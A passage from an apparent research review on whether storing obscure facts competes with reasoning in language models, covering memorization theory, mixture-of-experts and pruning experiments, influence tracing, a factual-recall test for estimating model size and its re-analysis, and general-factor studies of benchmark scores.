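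### When memorizing rare cases is worthwhile

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that ignoring what a learner sees only once can be a mistake. His theory concerns classification, such as naming the animal in a photograph. Pictures labelled "bird" fall into many subgroups, such as a particular species seen from a particular angle. Most subgroups are rare, so many of them will appear exactly once in a training set.

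Some of these single examples are so unusual that the learner will almost never encounter anything like them again. Others come from subgroups that each make up about one picture in n, and there are enough of these subgroups that new pictures will often belong to one. The learner can't distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorize the labels of both to do well on new pictures from the subgroups.

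Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subgroup. If there are ten possible labels, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that doesn't memorize these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

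The theorem requires that the subgroups have a long tail of frequencies, that the learner cannot work out a rare example's label from the rest of the data, and that learning one example helps with others in the same subgroup. Motavita's founding year meets these conditions in a narrow sense. It can't be inferred from the rest of the training text, and a model that memorizes it can answer later questions about it in other wording. Storing the year therefore improves performance on questions about Motavita, but the theorem gives no reason to expect better performance on geometry or on questions about other towns. The theorem also doesn't account for the capacity used to store the year, which is limited in a small model.

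The theorem is more relevant to Goedecke's worry that a model's capabilities may depend on the examples it has memorized. A rare method of proof or an unusual kind of programming error could be a subgroup in Feldman's sense, and a model that had seen it once would benefit from memorizing it. A developer who suppressed all memorization of rare text to get rid of trivia would lose these cases too. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further, arguing that a model can combine rare things it has memorized to handle new cases. For instance, a model that has memorized the coordinates of Motavita and Tipacoque can calculate the distance between them even if that distance appears nowhere in its training text.

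It is uncertain how much of this carries over to large language models. Researchers first tested the theory on language tasks three years after Feldman proposed it, according to *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

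Morris and colleagues' results are closer to Karpathy's view that a poor memory forces a learner to look for general patterns. The models they trained on ordinary web text memorized individual passages as long as they had room. The models' predictions on new text began to improve only when the training text contained more information than the models could hold. One explanation is that a model that runs out of room has to share information between passages, which produces general patterns.

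Today's large models train on far more text than they can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size that trained on about 7,000 gigabytes. If models generalize because they are short of room, removing obscure facts from the training text would slightly reduce the shortage, whereas making the model smaller would increase it.

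## Training and weight-removal experiments on knowledge and reasoning

Experiments that train models or remove some of their weights can test two premises of the argument against storing obscure facts: that reasoning doesn't depend on these facts (premise 4) and that they take up capacity reasoning could use (premise 1). Premise 4 could be true and premise 1 false, in which case removing the facts would leave reasoning intact but wouldn't give it more capacity.

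To test premise 1 directly, researchers would train two models of the same size on the same reasoning text and add many obscure facts to the training text of only one. Most of the relevant experiments are less direct, and either change a model's size, design or mix of training text or remove some of its weights (parameters) after training.

### Larger models or more training text

The computation needed to train a model is roughly

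B ≈ 6 × p × t

where p is the number of parameters and t is the number of tokens the model reads. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a developer can train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million parameters on 5 billion. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked whether the best balance depends on the task. (They are a different group from the Roberts and colleagues who introduced closed-book testing.) They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, then measured how much probability each model gave to the right answers on knowledge tests such as TriviaQA and on coding tests.

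For a given amount of training compute, the best model for knowledge questions was larger and trained on less data than the best model for predicting general text, while the best model for coding was smaller and trained on more. The researchers noticed this difference on one group of tests, then confirmed it on another group they had set aside.

The difference could have come from the training text, which was 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. So at the smallest budget, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%. A larger share of either kind of text raised the best model size for that kind of task. But at equal shares, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code, and it grew faster. The researchers suspect that knowledge is harder to compress, as Xu and colleagues also propose.

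As code replaced knowledge-rich text in the training data, the models got better at coding and worse at knowledge questions. The amount of computation was fixed, so more code meant less training on other text. That reduction may explain the worse knowledge scores without any competition for parameters. Roberts and colleagues also used coding to stand in for reasoning, and they acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

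### Changing how much reasoning text a model reads

Other experiments vary reasoning text instead of factual text. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), a model trained from the start on a large, diverse collection of reasoning examples scored 9.09 points higher on average than one trained on a smaller, less diverse collection. The largest gains were in mathematics, science and coding, while scores on tests of common sense and general knowledge changed little.

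Adding reasoning text to pretraining data can help only up to a point. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) describes models with 150 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens of ordinary mathematical web pages and worked reasoning problems. Prediction error was lowest when the worked problems made up 20% of the mixture, and replacing more of the web pages raised the error. The web pages were about mathematics, though, so this doesn't show that training on a table of founding dates would help.

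*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tries to keep knowledge and reasoning from becoming entangled, which was Karpathy's complaint about internet text. Before a model reads any ordinary text, it trains briefly on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms. The sequences contain no facts about the world, but training on them improves what the model later learns from language, code and mathematics. An earlier study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), located structures inside such models that help them learn algorithmic tasks. So at least some of the structures that support reasoning can form without facts, contrary to the strongest version of Goedecke's worry that concrete examples are "load-bearing". The models later trained on ordinary text, so these experiments don't produce a reasoning model that has never read any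 facts.

### Adding memory without adding computation

Mixture-of-experts models allow a cleaner test because a developer can add parameters to them without adding computation per token. Each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. If adding experts improves recall but not reasoning, the two abilities depend on different resources.

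In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) first tried this on two artificial tasks. In one, models had to memorize a phone book of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, and the researchers recorded the largest book from which each model could recall more than 90% of the numbers. The size of that book depended on the model's total parameters, whether or not it used them all for every token. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than an ordinary model with ten times as many parameters.

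The second task was to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. The test networks were new, so memorizing the training examples didn't help. Extra experts made little difference. Accuracy depended on active parameters, which in these models meant their width.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved versions of both results for single-layer models. An ordinary model needs on the order of n parameters, all of them active, to memorize labels for n random examples that each consist of vectors of m numbers. A mixture-of-experts model can do this with about √(n × m) active parameters. For a million examples and m = 100, that is about 10,000 instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors. But a mixture-of-experts model that is too narrow can't work out whether two points in a network are connected through a third, however many experts it has, while a wider ordinary model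 can.

Finally, they trained models on about 65 billion tokens of real text. Mixture-of-experts models roughly matched ordinary models with the same total number of parameters on quiz questions, but did worse on mathematics and common-sense tests. Their scores also dropped more than those of ordinary models between mathematics problems from the training data and new ones, which suggests that they had memorized some of the exercises. This fits Karpathy's view that a good memory can get in the way of learning general methods, although it concerns memory for exercises rather than obscure facts.

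Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that adding experts can lower reasoning scores. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. TriviaQA scores kept rising as they added experts. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose at first and then fell, even though the models were still getting better at predicting their training text. Reasoning scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters in these experiments. Models trained mainly on code showed a similar reversal on coding tests.

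The researchers tried to recover the lost performance by training the models further with reinforcement learning, and by having each model solve every problem 128 times and taking its most common answer. Both methods raised scores, but the models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer.

In these experiments, adding capacity eventually made reasoning worse, which contradicts Premise 1's prediction that a model with more capacity will reason better. Total capacity therefore can't have been what limited the models' reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning needs more computation per token and more training per parameter, and that adding experts leaves each expert with less training text. They expect that with more training text, reasoning might benefit from more experts than it did here.

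### Removing weights from a trained model

A developer can also shrink a model after training by pruning it, which means setting some of its weights to zero. If the pruned model fails at recall but keeps other abilities, those abilities don't need all the weights that recall needs.

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed weights from four models of 13 to 33 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the largest share they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original level. When the models answered questions from memory, the limit was 30% on TriviaQA and 40% on another quiz set. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the limit was 50% to 60%. When the passage gave a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, and the models had to follow the passage rather than their memory, the limit was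 70%.

The models were equally robust at learning a rule from examples. Each prompt contained 32 lists of four whole numbers, sorted into classes by a hidden rule, and the model had to classify a new list. Accuracy held up until the researchers had removed 60% to 70% of the weights.

Models trained at smaller sizes showed the same pattern. Within one family, recall was noticeably worse at 13 billion parameters than at 30 billion, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model answered questions from a passage nearly as well as the largest. Jin and colleagues conjecture that storing more facts takes more parameters, whereas one small mechanism can learn many different rules from a prompt.

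But classifying a list of numbers doesn't require a long chain of reasoning. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) pruned models that write out their reasoning, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They tested the Llama model on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, here from memory; AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems; FOLIO, a logic test; and Temporal Sequences, which requires working out when something could have happened. The scores are percentages from a single run.

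| Weights removed | MuSiQue | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Recall fails first here too, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning damages knowledge more than reasoning. However, competition mathematics fails soon afterwards, long before the two easier reasoning tests, so the order depends on a test's difficulty as well as on whether it requires stored facts. The MuSiQue result is also based on a small drop from an already low score. A second model, with 32 billion parameters, scored only 1% on MuSiQue before pruning, so it can't help settle the order.

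Zhang and colleagues also tried quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Quantizing the Llama model to 3 bits per weight with one common method cut its MuSiQue score by about two thirds, from 13.3% to 4.7%, and its AIME score by less than a third, from 65.6% to 46.7%.

### Removing the weights tied to memorization

Ordinary pruning removes whichever weights seem to matter least to the model's output, whether or not they store facts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to find the parts of a model used for memorization and remove only those.

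Merullo and colleagues' method relies on how much a model's average prediction error grows when its weights change slightly. A combined change to many weights is called a direction. Changing the weights along a direction that supports a skill used on all kinds of text, such as grammar, raises the average error noticeably. If the direction supports only one memorized passage, the error on that passage may rise sharply, but the average over millions of passages barely changes. The researchers ranked the directions by this effect on the average, called curvature, and removed those with the least. They edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and didn't need a list of what the model had memorized.

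Before the edit, the model could complete nearly every passage in a set of web texts it had memorized. Afterwards it completed 3.4% of them word for word. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
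| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy barely changed on questions about a country's largest city, which appears often in training text, but fell by 78% on questions about companies' chief executives, the rarest kind of fact in the comparison. A developer who wanted a model with a "basic curriculum" but no trivia would want roughly this pattern.

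Logical reasoning survived the weight removal well, which supports premise 4, but it didn't clearly improve. The model gained a few points on logic expressions and on ordering three objects, but its average over 27 varied reasoning tasks fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. Even a clear improvement would be little evidence about premise 1, because the researchers didn't retrain the model to use the space they had freed.

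### Why arithmetic suffered

The damage to arithmetic is surprising because mathematics is the usual example of reasoning. One GSM8K problem says that Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, then wrote down the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model gave the correct total of 260, but the edited model gave 220. The edited model could still plan the solution but could no longer do the final addition.

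Results on MMLU-Pro were similar. Editing lowered the model's score on mathematics questions from 23.4% to 15.8%, but its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

One explanation is that the model has memorized sums. If so, some of what people call mathematical reasoning depends on stored facts, and premise 4 is false of facts in general, though it could still be true of obscure facts. There are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, and each answer is one of 179 possibilities, which takes about 7.5 bits to store. At 2 bits per parameter, the whole table would take up about 30,000 parameters. Even the smallest cognitive core has room for that, and training would tend to keep these sums because they come up often.

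The other explanation is that the model calculates, but with machinery so specialized that ordinary text rarely uses it. A method that ranks directions by their average effect would therefore rank this machinery much like memorized material. Merullo and colleagues cite research on both sides, some describing a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic and some describing addition by trigonometry, and they don't claim to know which is right. Either way, a developer can't assume that everything a model seldom uses is trivia. A calculator could make up for lost arithmetic, but removing rarely used directions might damage other specialized skills that no simple tool can replace.

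### Tracing answers back to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the training text instead of the weights. They estimated how much each of 5 million documents influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A document's influence is how much the model's answer would change if the model were retrained without that document. Retraining millions of times is impossible, so they used a mathematical approximation. To check it, they removed the documents with the highest estimated influence from a smaller training stage and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

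Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as when Yale's Beinecke Library opened, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved doing a two-step calculation such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

For 55% of the smaller model's factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included one that stated the answer. The figure was 30% for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, and the influential documents usually showed how to solve that type of problem instead. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included some that gave the method as a formula or computer code.

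A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. A page that explains slopes helps with all of them. Most factual questions had no such link. For example, a page about the Beinecke Library helps with only one question. This supports a distinction between text that demonstrates a method and text that only lists facts, and it suggests that developers could leave out much of the second kind without hurting reasoning.

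The evidence is limited to very simple mathematics. The 5 million documents are a small sample of the models' training data, so Ruis and colleagues can't rule out that the models learned some answers from rare documents outside the sample. They consider this unlikely, partly because documents in the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but were not among the most influential.

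Models may still memorize sums despite that finding. Even if the 7-billion-parameter model had memorized that 3 × 7 = 21, documents containing that equation might not rank highly, because there are so many of them that each may have little influence. The Beinecke Library's opening year appears in far fewer documents, so each has more influence. The method is therefore much better at detecting memorized rare facts than memorized common ones, and both kinds of explanation for the arithmetic errors remain possible.

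### Where the results clash and where they agree

Some later pruning results appear to reverse the order that Jin and colleagues found. In *UniComp* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests after it was pruned with a common method. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that pruned models often wrote nonsense in reply to reasoning questions, and misplaced or dropped numbers when sorting a list. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) adds that pruning can make models reason less accurately and at greater length.

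Part of the conflict arises because the knowledge tests in *UniComp* are multiple-choice, so a model can earn points by guessing or by recognizing an answer it could no longer produce unaided. In the earlier example, a model scores 62.5% by knowing half the answers and guessing the rest. If pruning leaves it with 84% of that score, it still knows about 37% of the answers, which is 73% of what it knew before. Guessing therefore explains some, but not most, of the gap between 84% and 40%.

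Errors also compound over long solutions. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error 82% of the time. If pruning lowers its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed only 36% of the time. A large drop on a reasoning test can therefore come from slight damage to every step, and doesn't mean that the model has kept its facts but lost its ability to reason.

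The fairest comparisons keep the type of question the same and change only whether the prompt supplies the facts. Jin and colleagues made this comparison, as did Merullo and colleagues with TriviaQA, and both found that accuracy fell more on questions answered from memory than on questions with a passage. In the experiments with added experts, the extra parameters reliably improved recall but helped reasoning much less. Recall therefore depends more on the number of parameters than the ability to use supplied information does.

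This doesn't mean that a model has one part for facts and another for reasoning. When Jin and colleagues pruned different kinds of layer separately, recall depended most on the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. But Zhang and colleagues found that one feed-forward component in the final layer was especially important for reasoning. In a model with 8 billion parameters, storing only that component, 0.7% of the weights, at 3-bit precision lowered average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 65.2% to 48.9%. Merullo and colleagues could separate memorization from logic because they removed directions within layers instead of whole components, but the removal still impaired some arithmetic as well as recall of trivia.

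There is fairly good evidence that logic and reading comprehension can survive the loss of many rare facts, but much weaker evidence that storing those facts was holding reasoning back. Most of the extra parameters in a mixture-of-experts model are idle for any given token, so facts stored there take little from the computation that reasoning seems to need. Competition between storing facts and reasoning is more plausible in a small dense model, where every parameter is used for every token. Karpathy has this kind of model in mind for a cognitive core.

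## What comparisons across released models show

Training experiments can isolate a cause, but most of them use models far smaller than the ones people rely on. Released models cover a wider range of sizes, from about a hundred million parameters to more than a trillion, and their developers trained them in many different ways. Researchers can compare them to find out whether recall and reasoning have improved together, and whether a good fact score predicts other abilities.

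### Estimating a model's size from the facts it knows

In April 2026 Bojie Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, published *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a test for estimating the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The idea is that a model that recalls many obscure facts must have enough parameters to hold them. Li later revised the paper in response to criticism. The revision changed his size estimates considerably but not the main findings.

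The test has 1,400 questions, with 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. One question in the easiest tier is about the capital of Norway. One in the fifth is about the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810), much like the question about Motavita. One in the seventh is about which body of water the Russian river Bolshaya Khopa flows into (the Soyana). GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers, but it could only write questions about facts it could recall, so Li took most of the harder ones from Wikidata and from publication records of computer scientists. In the questions about researchers, the model gets a name and must give the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

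Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models, ranging from a half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weakest landmark that answered a question correctly determines its tier. For example, a question goes into the third tier if a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters got it right and the two smaller landmarks got it wrong. The seventh tier holds questions that all six failed. Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker landmark had answered correctly where a stronger one had failed, which he took as a sign that the question was ambiguous.

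He then tested 93 open-weight models of known size. In the revised version, a model's score is its accuracy averaged over the seven tiers, and it follows

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 24% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 40% for 10 billion, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

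The gain is steady on average but uneven across the seven tiers. Even small models answer most of the easiest questions, so a tenfold increase in size adds only about 7 points there. It adds about 30 points in the fourth tier and 2 in the seventh, where nearly every model fails. As models grow, they improve mainly on the tiers they are partway through learning, and the average over all seven stays close to a straight line.

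Li discarded questions that a weaker landmark model answered and a stronger one failed. This favours questions on which larger models do better, so the link with size looks tighter than it would for a random set of facts. Leaving out one model at a time barely changed Li's fit, but this check doesn't correct for the selection of questions. SimpleQA provides some independent support for the link because OpenAI didn't choose its questions this way. Among ten open-weight models with published SimpleQA scores, size accounted for 90% of the variation.

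Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the sample, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explain only 41%. Li's fitted line for these models gives a score of about 68% for a model with 600 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. The line for ordinary models gives 66% at 600 billion parameters and 48% at 37 billion, so the mixture-of-experts model's recall is closer to that of an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. Jelassi and colleagues found the same pattern with their artificial phone books, and Smith and colleagues found it with academic references.

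### Why a town's founding year is unusually hard

To see which facts models tend to know, Li also compared the share of models that answered a question correctly with how often people had viewed the subject's page on English Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.77 across 78 questions about places and institutions. On a larger set of questions, the share of models answering correctly had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of languages in which Wikipedia covers the subject.

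A subject's fame helps models recall names more than it helps them recall years. For the most prominent subjects, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47%. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. This may be because texts about a famous bridge, for example, repeat its name often but mention its opening year only occasionally.

Questions about the founding years of towns and other places were the hardest kind that Li compared. Models answered them correctly 31 percentage points less often than the subjects' prominence would predict, but did 20 points better than predicted on the founding years of journals. Li suggests that a town's founding date usually appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page, while other texts mention the town in connection with weather, sport or transport. If he is right, more writing about Motavita would do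 little to teach models that it was founded in 1816 unless the writing included that date.

This refines the work of Kandpal and colleagues, who counted documents that mention both the subject and the answer. A subject's general popularity is a poor substitute for that count. A benchmark full of the founding dates of towns and cities therefore tests a kind of fact that training text rarely repeats, even for fairly well-known places.

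### Reasoning scores rose while recall stood still

Other researchers have proposed a "densing law", under which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. A new model could then match one twice its size released that much earlier. Li tested whether this holds for recall by estimating how scores change with release date among models of the same size. He made the same estimate for four well-known benchmarks, using developers' published scores.

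| Test | Number of models | Variation explained by size | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | +0.03 points |
| Li's questions | 93 | 91% | +0.09 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +1.99 points |

On this trend, a model released a year after another of the same size would score about 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond but recall about the same number of obscure facts. MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which mix recall with reasoning, fall in between.

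The SimpleQA trend could change noticeably with one unusual score because it is based on only ten models, and developers choose which scores to publish. Li's result on his own questions is much more reliable because he ran every model himself. On a slightly larger set of 100 models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, he estimated a gain of 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), whereas the densing law would predict about 1.3. Even the top of the interval is only about 4 points a year, roughly the gain from making a model 1.8 times larger, whereas a year's progress under the densing law would equal a nearly elevenfold increase in size.

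The rise in GPQA scores has several possible causes. Developers have trained models on more science and mathematics problems, many newer models have a thinking mode, and some may have been trained on GPQA questions. The trend therefore doesn't measure how much better the parameters themselves have become at reasoning, but it shows that developers found ways to raise scores without making models larger.

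OpenAI's Pro models, which spend more computation on reasoning, allow a rough comparison within a single generation. In three of the four pairs Li tested, the Pro version scored only about one point higher than the ordinary version on his questions. In the fourth, it scored 5.5 points higher.

If storing obscure facts competed closely with reasoning for parameters, recall should have fallen as developers made large gains in reasoning, but at a given model size it didn't. A comparison of released models can't rule out that reasoning would have improved even faster in models that stored fewer facts. The results also count against van der Giessen's suspicion that developers are trading knowledge for reasoning, at least for open-weight models of the same size. A developer who replaces a large model with a smaller one would still lose facts.

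Li's explanation for the flat trend, which is close to Xu and colleagues' hypothesis, is that better training can make reasoning more compact but can't reduce the space needed to store a fact such as a founding year. This limit matters only if the models have no room for more facts, which the comparison doesn't establish. Models might store more of the obscure facts if their training text repeated them more often, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Developers may have used the extra training on other material.

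### A re-analysis of the size estimates

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention for its estimates of secret model sizes, including about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”*, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026) reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. In that version, each wrong answer subtracted a point, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score in a tier. According to the paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer. Models with under a billion parameters averaged about 5% with the floor at zero and −39% without it, while models with over 500 billion averaged 57% and 51%. Because the floor brought the scores of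 small and large models closer together, the same difference in score implied a larger difference in size. Ten extra points corresponded to nearly five times as many parameters with the floor, but only 2.3 times as many without it.

The other problem was that some questions were ambiguous or wrong. Sturgeon and Chan flagged 131 of the 1,400, mostly because several researchers or places shared a name. One question asks which country Cape Simpson is in. The official answer is Greenland, but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and the Antarctic. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by another researcher with at least 50 citations.

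Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% prediction interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan don't believe 1.5 trillion is the true size either. They present the change as evidence that the method depends too heavily on the analyst's choices. Results for models of known size support their caution. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but the original method estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected one estimated 0.68 trillion.

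Three of Li's findings passed all their checks. Recall rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, it hasn't improved over time at a given size, and total parameters predict it better than active ones. They cautioned that the mixture-of-experts models had similar numbers of active parameters, which makes active parameters look like a worse predictor than they are. Estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.69 using active parameters and 1.49 using total parameters. They also rejected Li's claim to have disproved the densing law, because the law's creators had not meant it to cover factual recall.

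Li accepted the criticism. He replied that he had produced the paper, code, data and website with AI agents in about four days, to test what the agents could do. He said nobody had reviewed the work before he posted it. He agreed that he should have given a range instead of a single number for each model, and wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

Li's revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers, so no score can be negative and it doesn't matter whether the code has a floor. He also removed 89 questions that his own audit had flagged. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A range this wide is of little use for judging the size of a particular model. The findings about recall, size and release date don't depend on this estimate, because they come from models whose sizes are public.

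### When caution looks like lost knowledge

Removing the penalty solved one problem, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* now gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so it can't distinguish a cautious model from an ignorant one.

Estimating a model's size from its factual recall score can be misleading. Without thinking mode, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, Opus 4.7 scored 67.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. Li attributes most of this fall to the later models declining to answer far more often. His formula would convert the scores to about 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters, but he doesn't believe Anthropic cut its model to less than a fifth of its size over two releases.

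The contrast is greatest between two smaller Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 declined 85%, so Sonnet 4 could not have scored above 15% there, however many of the facts it had stored. The researcher questions add to the effect because they include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person.

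A model that guesses freely benefits from the same rule. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly in the three hardest tiers, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. With no penalty for wrong answers, Li's method estimates that GPT-4.1 has 2.2 trillion parameters, about four times its estimate of 538 billion for Opus 4.7. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the estimate is 1.2 trillion for both models.

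Abstention may not explain the whole decline. Li measured how often two models give the same wrong answer about a rare fact. This happens often when one model is a lightly modified version of the other, and almost never when their developers trained them separately. By this measure, Anthropic had substantially retrained Opus 4.7 instead of just adjusting Opus 4.6, so the two may have stored different facts. The evidence is weak because both models gave wrong answers on only 15 questions. A better test would make the cautious models answer every question and count how many they got right.

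GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both Li's questions (68.7% against 75.8%) and FACTS Parametric. Here too, accuracy alone can't show whether the drop came from a smaller model, different training text or more abstention.

### A general factor across models

People often take a high fact score as a sign that a model is good in general, and this has some basis because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types.

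Factor analysis tests whether a few hidden quantities could account for such correlations. If one quantity accounts for most of the variation across many tests, researchers call it a general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a factor analysis of 591 models' scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

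Three of their tests measured knowledge, using MMLU questions on subjects such as law, health, marketing and world facts. Scores on these three were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. They also correlated with scores on the GSM8K word problems (0.71 to 0.75) and on a set of questions about statistics and algebra (0.81 to 0.86). The knowledge and reading tests also shared a smaller factor of their own. So a model's knowledge score partly measured its general level and partly measured something that the mathematics tests didn't capture.

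Other studies also find one dominant factor, though its share of the variation depends on the models and tests.

| Study | Models and tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 models, 10 tests | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) | 19 models, 5 tests | 90% |
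| Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* | dozens of benchmarks, many missing scores | about 50% |

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports how test scores correlated after the general factor was removed. MMLU scores had almost no correlation with GSM8K scores, and negative correlations with scores on MATH, a harder mathematics test (−0.35), and HumanEval, a coding test (−0.40). These results do not establish that models with more knowledge than their general level predicts are worse at mathematics and coding, because removing what a few tests have in common makes some negative correlations inevitable. With five tests that contribute equally, the remaining correlations average −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs between abilities. Nineteen models are also too few to settle the question.

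None of these results directly shows how tests of obscure facts relate to general ability. MMLU's multiple-choice questions cover well-documented subjects and are quite unlike SimpleQA's. Epoch AI includes SimpleQA Verified among the 59 benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, a single scale of general ability. Its inclusion doesn't establish that the test measures general ability, because the index is built on the assumption that all its benchmarks share a common scale. A correlation between the index and SimpleQA Verified would also be partly circular, because SimpleQA Verified scores are used to calculate the index.

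### How size can link facts to reasoning

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores often just reflect model size, so a general factor need not be a general ability. He applies this argument to Ilić and Gignac's approach and to that of Ruan and colleagues (2024), who condensed benchmark scores into a few numbers and used them to predict performance on new tasks. According to Kearns, the most important of these numbers also tracks size. When he built a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and his model predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately.

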